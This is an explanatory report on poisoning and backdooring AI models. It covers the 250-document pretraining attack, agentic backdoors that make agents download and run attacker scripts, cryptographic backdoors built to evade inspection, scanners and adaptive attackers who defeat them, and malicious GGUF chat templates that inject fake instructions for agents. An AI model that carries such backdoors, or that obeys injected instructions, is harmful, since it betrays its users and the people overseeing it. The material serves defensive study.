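| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | One poisoned token in | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
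|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 | Fails | Works | Works |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 | Fails | Works | Works |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 | Fails | Works | Works |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 | Fails | Works | Works |

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The models learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had by then trained on far more clean text.

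### Why the count matters

Under the old assumption of 0.1%, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. The attack needed roughly a six-hundredth of that amount. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set draws on more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to plant the same few documents.

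This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's limit on poisoned data, because that limit concerns average error and ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. The trigger's rarity may also explain why dilution didn't help. Training on clean documents doesn't teach the model what should follow the trigger, so adding more of them does little to undo the poisoning.

The team found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many the model was trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

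They also attacked fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Here the poisoned examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply if the trigger was present. One formula that fitted the results was

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. If n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the formula implies that the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, but this one shows what "near-constant" means in their title.

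### What the study left open

In the pretraining experiments, the models learned only to write gibberish or switch language. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the researchers, announced that the attack works "regardless of model size or training data volume". That claim is stronger than the evidence, because the experiments covered roughly a twentyfold range of model sizes and the largest model was far smaller than those at the frontier.

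Souly and colleagues also took most of their measurements before post-training, which every commercial assistant goes through. In a small test, they gave models with the language-switching backdoor further training on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic post-training.

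Getting the documents into the training set is a separate obstacle. The 250 documents are those the model is trained on, after the developer has chosen sources and removed unwanted pages. If the developer keeps one web page in ten, the attacker has to publish about 2,500. Even so, earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common open training set. That is more than 1,600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest training run.

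### What researchers found in 2026

The most important extension is to agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that issue commands on a computer, using a full, clean post-training process. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at the targeted company might type without help from the attacker.

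At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the file-path trigger made the largest agent produce the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the rare string did so on 10.5%. Per attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The attack was stronger in larger models, and clean post-training did not remove it.

But 250 documents had no effect at any model size that Hu and colleagues tried. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. These documents were only about 200 tokens long, so comparing document counts with the gibberish study isn't quite fair. But 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, and the backdoor still rarely worked. An attacker apparently needs more material for a behaviour that has to survive post-training and produce a correct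 command.

A fixed count didn't predict success either. In single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. The share of poison fell steadily across the three runs, so it doesn't explain the pattern either. Much of this may be chance variation in training, since three otherwise identical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.1% poison gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. The safest reading is that 250 documents is the right number for one simple behaviour, and that nobody has a reliable number for harder ones.

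Separate work on fine-tuning also supports a near-constant number of poisoned samples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model reveal examples from its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned samples, the attack stayed about equally effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, although that is only a fourfold range.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

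Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave the model unable to tell whether German goes with number lists or with Michael. The clean lists settle the question. In a simple regression model, the fraction of the trait that passes to the copy is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task or to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues present this as a simplified hypothesis. Their language-model experiments fine-tuned two small models, and they did not test pretraining. A minimum count still applied, since Qwen3-8B, the model in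 this experiment, needed about 500 poisoned lists however many clean ones it had.

Other kinds of damage do depend on the poisoned fraction of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction and C and a vary with model size and training time. Clean data therefore does dilute an attack meant to make a model worse at everything.

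The evidence on persistence is also mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned public discussion posts made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The agent experiments showed the opposite trend. Training on ordinary conversations may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger absent from those conversations, but neither study tested this explanation.

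### Checking the data before training

In May 2025, five months before the 250-document study, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and international partners. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is mainly for organisations that use AI systems but also addresses those that train them.

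It recommends keeping a signed log, which nobody can rewrite, of where data came from. To stop the attack at this stage, the developer would have to notice that 250 pages, perhaps on many sites, share an author with a hidden purpose. Trusting only well-known sites wouldn't be enough, because strangers can write on many of them.

The guidance also recommends cryptographic hashes, which work like the checksums described earlier. They are effective against split-view poisoning, which exploits datasets published as lists of web addresses. An attacker buys an expired domain on the list and changes what later downloaders receive, sometimes for as little as $60 in total. A hash made when the curator compiled the list exposes the change. But if the data was already poisoned when it was hashed, it will still match the hash. NSA also concedes that ordinary web crawls have no original curated version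 to hash.

A filter has to find 250 poisoned documents among what may be hundreds of millions. Suppose there are 200 million and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag 200,000 harmless documents along with any poisoned ones it caught, too many for people to read. But the developer can delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the clean documents, so false alarms matter less than misses. Removing 151 of the 250 would leave 99, and in the study even 100 were too few to poison a model. However, an attacker who expects the filter to catch 99% can publish 25,000 documents, only 0.016% of the largest training set, and still get 250 through.

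Random tokens are probably the easiest poison to filter, because almost any test for readable language would reject them. Hu and colleagues got their best results with documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. A filter would have to recognise that a plausible technical remark is malicious. Clarke's number lists are harder still to filter, since they contain no German and do nothing on their own, so a reviewer who tests that batch separately would find it harmless. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising features that reveal a batch's source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data, but they haven't tested this. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoned fine-tuning data can survive defences applied to the data.

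Removing duplicates helps against an attacker who posts one page 250 times. In the gibberish study, each document had its own opening and random tokens, and the documents shared only a six-character trigger, so a tool that looks for near-identical documents would not group them. Hu and colleagues also varied the topic and style of their documents.

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely helped against a small number of poisoned samples, and in Clarke's experiments it created the backdoor. These findings have undermined the official guidance, which suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, if they are few, so that the model "forgets" them. Training on clean data after the poisoning is more promising, since it gradually weakened the backdoor in Pythia.

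The guidance describes filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid it for now. Organisations that buy a finished model should ask the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate gives limited assurance, because it doesn't cover documents that an attacker has planted undetected.

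### Testing after training

These models would have passed ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger.

Even a short trigger is hard to guess. There are roughly 735 billion strings of six ordinary keyboard characters, and a million random guesses would cover less than 0.001% of them. When Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned Llama models triggers similar to the real one, the models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who came close would usually see no sign of the backdoor. Testers can instead look for a backdoor in the model's parameters, but that approach has its own limits.

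The file-path trigger is easier to activate by accident. A company might activate it by testing an agent on its own file names, but an outside laboratory using generic examples would not.

### What monitoring could see

Once the system is running, the operator no longer has to guess the trigger, because an attacker, or a user who enters it by accident, supplies it. Some of the resulting behaviours are easier to detect than others. Gibberish is obvious to users, and software can detect it by its perplexity. An unexpected switch to German is nearly as easy to catch. If the backdoor makes an assistant comply with harmful requests, a second model that screens answers could flag the harmful content without recognising the trigger.

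The NSA's guidance suggests a slow decline in a system's performance probably means the world has changed, while an abrupt decline points to an attack. A backdoor would go undetected under this rule because it leaves overall performance normal.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run, with restricted permissions, lists of allowed operations and human approval for risky commands. Human approval may not help much here, because many of the test prompts asked the agent to set up software, and downloading and running an installation script is a normal way to do that. The script's address is the suspicious part. An agent that can download only from approved addresses could not fetch the script, whatever the trigger was, unless the attacker had hosted it at one of them.

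Investigators could also get the address, and probably the trigger, from a log of the blocked command. If the developer has kept the training data, they could search it for both and then use the provenance records to see who published the documents. Deleting the documents would not repair the model, since its parameters already reflect them. The developer would have to retrain the model or try to train the behaviour away. Training it away worked in Souly's small tests but failed in Hu's agents, where the clean post-training was not aimed at the backdoor.

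## Backdoors that inspection may be unable to find

A company that buys a finished model from a supplier usually gets the parameters and code, but no training data and no trustworthy record of how the supplier trained it. The company can still test the model and study its parameters before using it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any such inspection could guarantee that the supplier hadn't planted a backdoor.

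Their example is a bank that pays a fictional firm called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves them. Snoogle runs the whole training process, so it has far more power than an attacker who can only plant poisoned documents on the web.

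Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They prove separate results for black-box inspectors and white-box inspectors, who see the code and every parameter.

### A signature hidden in the input

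The simplest version of the backdoor uses a secret password of, say, 128 bits. Snoogle divides the bits of an application into 128 groups and adds a check to the model. The check tests whether each group has an odd or even number of ones, and overrides the model's decision if all 128 results match the password. An ordinary application matches by accident with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. A tester who tried a billion applications a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding a match. Snoogle can make any application match by changing at most one bit in each group.

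The model contains the password, which is a problem for Snoogle. Anyone who reads the code can use the password, and someone who collects enough cleaned applications can work it out.

A digital signature solves this. It is a number computed from a message with a secret signing key. Anyone with the matching verification key can check that the signature belongs to the message, but nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

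Snoogle builds the verification key into the model and keeps the signing key. It treats each application as three parts: most of the content (w), one bit for the decision Snoogle wants (y), and enough other bits to hold a signature (s). If h is the honest model, which outputs a number between −1 for "refuse" and 1 for "approve", the backdoored model computes

(−1)ʸ, if s is a valid signature of (w, y)

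h(w, y, s), otherwise

To clean an application, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into s. The model finds a valid signature and outputs 1, so the bank approves the loan. The signature covers the rest of the application, so the applicant can't reuse the signature on a different one.

A tester who sees only outputs gets the same answers from the original and backdoored models unless an input contains a valid signature. The main step in the proof is that any reliable black-box test for this backdoor could also be used to forge signatures, which a secure signature scheme prevents. The construction works for any model whose inputs are long enough. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also needs them.

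The condition on length matters in practice because widely used schemes produce signatures of 512 bits. A loan form with a name, an age and an income has little room to hide 512 bits, but a photograph with a million pixels could hide them in the lowest bit of 512 colour values.

A white-box inspector, who can read the model, has a better chance of finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that such an inspector may recognise the signature check, and the bank could then refuse the model, even though it could never produce an input that triggers the backdoor. They also show how to build the check as a network only four layers deep, which would look more natural inside a larger network, but they don't prove that an inspector would miss it.

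### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

The second result holds even against an inspector who sees every parameter and all the training data. It covers a much smaller family of models: networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and then leaves alone. Only the output layer learns from data. In the main case, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit has a random list of weights g and a random shift b, and computes

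φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g·x means multiplying each input value by its weight and adding the results. The model approves or refuses according to the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines.

Snoogle picks a secret list of numbers k and draws every g so that g·k falls extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 3.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds k to the input. If g·k is 3.5, the angle inside the cosine grows by 2π × 3.5 = 7π, and moving a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign:

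cos(θ + 7π) = −cos(θ)

This happens in every hidden unit at once, so the weighted sum changes sign and the decision flips. The proof assumes that the original sum wasn't too close to zero. Most entries of k can be zero, so for a model with a million input values, k could change about 1,000 of them, or even 100.

To an inspector who sees the weights g but not k, the weights look like draws from the ordinary bell curve that the honest algorithm uses. A program that could tell the difference could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and they are basing new encryption methods on that belief. Goldwasser and colleagues use a different hard problem to construct a similar backdoor for another type of one-layer random network.

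In the notation θ = A(D), Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure A uses, and leaves the data D and the rest of A unchanged. The bank could supply its own data, demand a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on it, and still receive a backdoored model.

This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version avoids, because the same k works on every input. If the bank obtains the same application before and after cleaning, it can subtract one version from the other to find k. It can then confirm the backdoor by computing g·k for each hidden unit and checking that all the results lie near half-integers. The bank could start by looking for a refused application followed by a nearly identical approved one.

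### How far the proof reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues write that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is broader than what they prove. For arbitrary models, they show only that testing outputs isn't enough to detect a backdoor. Their result about inspecting parameters covers two kinds of shallow network with a random first layer. Modern image and language models train every layer, and the paper leaves open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random numbers would survive such training. The theorems also describe how the difficulty of detection grows with the size of the problem, not how many hours it would take to inspect a particular network.

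If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor. The same limit applies to certifying robustness, because a supplier could deliver a model that has an adversarial example near every input, yet that no efficient test can distinguish from a model with none.

The backdoors attackers make in practice may still be detectable. Attackers usually make them by training on poisoned examples, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method cannot give them the protection of cryptography. Training on poisoned examples teaches a model which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does. A trigger rule too hard for the defender to learn would also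 be too hard for the attacker to install this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger rule succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The result assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which a buyer usually won't have before the first incident. It also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

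So the buyer's risk depends heavily on who trained the model. A supplier who controls the random numbers or writes parameters directly can use these cryptographic tricks, but someone who can only poison labelled examples cannot.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

If the bank knows exactly which algorithm it wants and needs only the supplier's computers, it can provide the random numbers itself and require a proof that the supplier used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also does not work if the bank is paying for expertise, because the supplier then chooses the algorithm.

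Training the model a little further on the bank's own data is cheaper but unreliable. This training adjusts parameters according to their effect on the output, and a signature check doesn't affect the output for any input the bank can produce, so the check typically survives. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a supplier can make any network completely resistant to further training by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any one parameter alters at most one vote, which leaves the output the same, so training adjusts nothing. A buyer would probably become suspicious of a model that never changes, though.

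They also propose smoothing, in which the bank adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. If r is the size of the noise, then changing an input by a distance of t changes the averaged output by at most about 3.84·t/r. With r = 10 and t = 1, that is 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too little to turn a firm refusal into an approval. The noise also makes the model less accurate. The average error can rise by up to

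2·L·r·√d

where L measures how steeply the correct answer changes and d is the number of input values. With L = 0.001 and d = 100, noise of size 10 could add 0.2. And if Snoogle knows r, it can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more basic problem. In its example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector from a supplier who has secretly whitelisted certain people. If the supplier has also corrupted the model's answers for every return similar to a whitelisted person's, the noise added by smoothing only produces more returns that the model clears. Smoothing therefore can't stop the whitelist, though it can stop a profile-cleaning service, which depends on small changes to the input.

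Their alternative is to remove backdoors without looking for them, as people wash their hands without checking for germs. It builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping round at 100, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks the program for three other results:

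20 + 57 = 77

30 − 57 = 73 (−27 wraps round to 73)

77 + 73 = 50 (150 wraps round to 50)

All three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct after enough repetitions. The user never asks the program for 20 + 30, the sum an attacker may have wanted it to get wrong.

The same idea works for a learned model if the correct answers have a suitable structure. For example, when the right score is close to a linear function of the input, the buyer can work out the score for one application from the model's scores for several random, ordinary-looking ones, which are usually right. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for linear and polynomial functions, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The method needs only query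 access and does not depend on how the supplier built the model, so it works even on undetectable backdoors.

The method requires knowing what kind of function gives the correct answers. A request to a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of adding 57, and the 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

### Scanners for language models

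Practical scanners look for traces that poisoning tends to leave, but they offer no guarantee. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed for people who have a model's files but don't know the trigger or what it does. It assumes that the model learned to respond to a trigger phrase through supervised fine-tuning.

The scanner first tries to get the model to repeat its training data. It supplies only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models reproduce the poisoned examples surprisingly often. In 12 poisoned versions of the small model Phi-4-mini, the training examples that came out most often all contained the trigger.

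Next, the scanner picks strings that recur in these outputs and places each one in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three effects of a real trigger: the model draws very little on the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, it chooses its next words from a much narrower range, and its output differs sharply from normal. The scanner then ranks the strings by how strongly they produce these effects.

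Inspection doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since part of it often sets off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce the harmful responses. But the Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers, and near matches mostly failed to set off the backdoor in the Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

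Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead looks for the trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the parameters, and the top-ranked token should belong to the trigger. The table gives the results for both methods, with the figures for Microsoft's scanner taken from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

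| Method | Kind of backdoor | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Trigger phrase with one fixed response | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones |
| Microsoft's scanner | Trigger phrase that leads to insecure code | Six models | Rebuilt a working trigger for most of them |
| Reading the parameters | Trigger phrase, ordinary attacker | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | Named an exact trigger token for 14 of 14 backdoors |
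| Reading the parameters | Trigger phrase, attacker who adapts to the method | 16 models | Named a trigger token for none |

The adaptive attacker in the last row kept the backdoor out of the part of the network that the method scans and filled that part with other changes. Plain noise was enough for those changes, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight models where Khilar tried this.

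The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 15% of clean models would have about a one-in-eight chance of clearing all 13. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal to anyone who scans a public repository. Suppose that 10 of a repository's 10,000 models have backdoors and the scanner flags 1% of the clean ones. It would find about nine of the backdoored models and raise about 100 false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner that classed clean models as "suspicious" in a test on three backdoored models and five clean ones.

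An analyst can test a flagged model by trying the suspected trigger, but finding a string that makes the model misbehave doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Many clean models have jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around their restrictions. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself, and the searches tended to find jailbreaks instead.

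Triggers that consist of a meaning rather than a fixed phrase are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied the idea behind Microsoft's first step to a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues set themselves an easier task, since they already knew the harmful action and only had to find what triggered it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

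Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner can't examine models available only through an online service, it may miss triggers someone inserted to identify a model as theirs, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images. The scanner's assumption about fine-tuning also leaves out backdoors that enter during pretraining, like those in the 250-document study. It would have nothing to extract from a signature backdoor, because the supplier adds the check directly, without poisoned examples, and every trigger is different.

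A buyer who finds a backdoor can reject the model, but removing the backdoor and keeping the model is harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect. A newer method, which applies a similar kind of training to the model's internal signals, has removed backdoors more successfully without developers needing to know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, which developers could then use to correct the model.

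Knowing where a model recognises its trigger doesn't necessarily tell us how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when triggered, and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features had no control over the switch, though suppressing certain others could stop it.

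Operators may be able to use such signals without removing anything. In experiments with backdoors that researchers had planted, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity detected when it was about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such a detector would rank a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, in some cases without being trained on the trigger. An operator could run the detector on every request, but an attacker who knew about it might train the backdoor to avoid it, as Khilar's adaptive attacker did with the parameters.

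## Tampering with a finished model: altered files and memory faults

Suppose the bank has tested and approved a supplier's fraud detector. It still has to copy the approved parameters from the supplier to its own disks, and then into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. An attacker can alter the file before the bank loads it, or alter the copy in memory afterwards. Checking the file can catch only the first kind of change.

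### Files that run code when opened

Many developers save models with pickle, a tool built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and some of these instructions call functions by name. Such a function might create an array to hold the weights, but an attacker can alter the file so that it calls a function that runs any command on the computer. Someone who loads the altered file just to get the parameters θ also runs the attacker's code.

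In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face, a public repository for sharing models. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, records that they contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's computer and takes commands from it. According to Wiz's *Malicious AI models bypass Picklescan detection*, the attackers put the shell at the start of the pickle instructions, and the file was broken further on. Python runs the instructions in order, so the shell opened before loading failed.

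Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, didn't flag either model. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual format, and the scanner couldn't properly read broken pickle files. Picklescan also relied on a list of dangerous functions, and ReversingLabs notes that researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had found functions that could run code but weren't on the list. A list of permitted functions would be harder to get around, since a legitimate model should need only a few.

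Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and Picklescan can now identify threats in broken files. SC Media reported that the two models resembled proofs of concept. Their unusual compression stopped PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, from loading them automatically, so they were probably not very effective for attacks. McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends scanning every model before deployment. An organisation can also refuse pickle files and accept only formats that store plain numbers, such as Safetensors.

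### Malicious files that don't use pickle

Banning pickle doesn't make every download safe. GGUF is a format for running language models on personal computers, and loading a GGUF file isn't supposed to run code. Wong (黃) reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* ("Free local AI hides a deadly trojan") that researchers scanned more than 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones with GGUF models. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November and 2,807 times by 29 November, when Hugging Face removed them.

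Programs that load a GGUF file stop reading where its data ends. In two of the repositories, the attackers had added an 11.47 MB trojan after that point. They also changed the chat template, the part of the file that determines how software arranges a conversation before passing it to the model. Neither change required altering the weights. The new template made the model start every reply with a command that looked like a technical fix. If a user pasted the command into a terminal, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could then record keystrokes and steal passwords.

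The other three repositories contained no trojan. When certain words appeared in a conversation, their templates inserted a fake system instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands could follow the instruction without asking the user.

Wong describes the first two models as clean at first. GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese report on the same case, states that both contained the trojan from the day they appeared, 14 and 16 November, but that nothing could launch it until the attackers changed the template on 26 November. If GIGAZINE is right, testing the models' replies would have revealed nothing for at least ten days, but a tool that checked for extra data at the end of the file could have found the trojan immediately.

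Pillar Security (2025) had warned about malicious GGUF templates in July 2025. The company sells AI security products, but the later attacks confirmed its warning. It says it reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, and that neither classed it as a vulnerability in its platform. That left users to check the templates themselves. Switching to Safetensors doesn't solve the problem, because the conversation settings are in a separate file that an attacker can also alter.

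Attackers can sometimes compromise users without altering a model file. In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a fake repository and told users to run a script, which installed data-stealing software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. But the security company that found the repository believed the count was "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

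### How model signing works

A checksum can show that a file has changed, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published checksum. A digital signature prevents this, because the attacker doesn't have the supplier's signing key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign a whole model, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

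Suppose the detector consists of a weights file and a configuration file. The supplier first computes a cryptographic hash H of each one:

h₁ = H(weights)

h₂ = H(configuration)

The supplier's software then writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest, and signs the list with a private key:

manifest = {weights: h₁, configuration: h₂}

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

It stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. The bank checks the signature with the supplier's public key, recomputes both hashes from the files on its own disk, and compares them with the manifest. It should load the model only if the signature is valid, the signer is the one it expected, and every hash matches.

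A single signature over the list is better than one for each file. If the supplier signed files separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and both signatures would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes a demonstration in which a signed small language model passes verification, then fails it after its configuration file is deleted.

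The supplier can sign with its own key, a company certificate, or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate tied to that identity, and the service records the signing in a public log. The supplier doesn't have to guard a long-lived key, although someone who takes over the account could presumably sign in the supplier's name.

### What a valid signature proves

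A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not how the model behaves, so a model poisoned before signing still passes verification. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A producer can add a signed claim that the model scored 95% on some test, but the signature only shows who made the claim.

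The signer's identity therefore matters as much as whether the signature is valid. Whoever uploaded the malicious GGUF files could have added valid signatures to them. The bank has to decide in advance whose signatures it accepts. It also has to know which version it wants, because the signature on an old release remains valid after the supplier has found a fault in that release.

CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only if the recipient verifies the signature and knows whose signature to expect. An insider could also change the weights after training but before signing, and the company would then sign the altered model. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as possible after training.

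NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signing specification was still under development in July 2026, when OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) discussed extending the chain of custody to datasets and agent workflows.

CoSAI recommends checking the signature again just before the software loads the model from disk into memory. That leaves very little time for anyone to alter the file unnoticed, but the signature doesn't protect the copy in memory.

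### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. The memory opens a row to read it, which slightly disturbs the rows nearby. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row may flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

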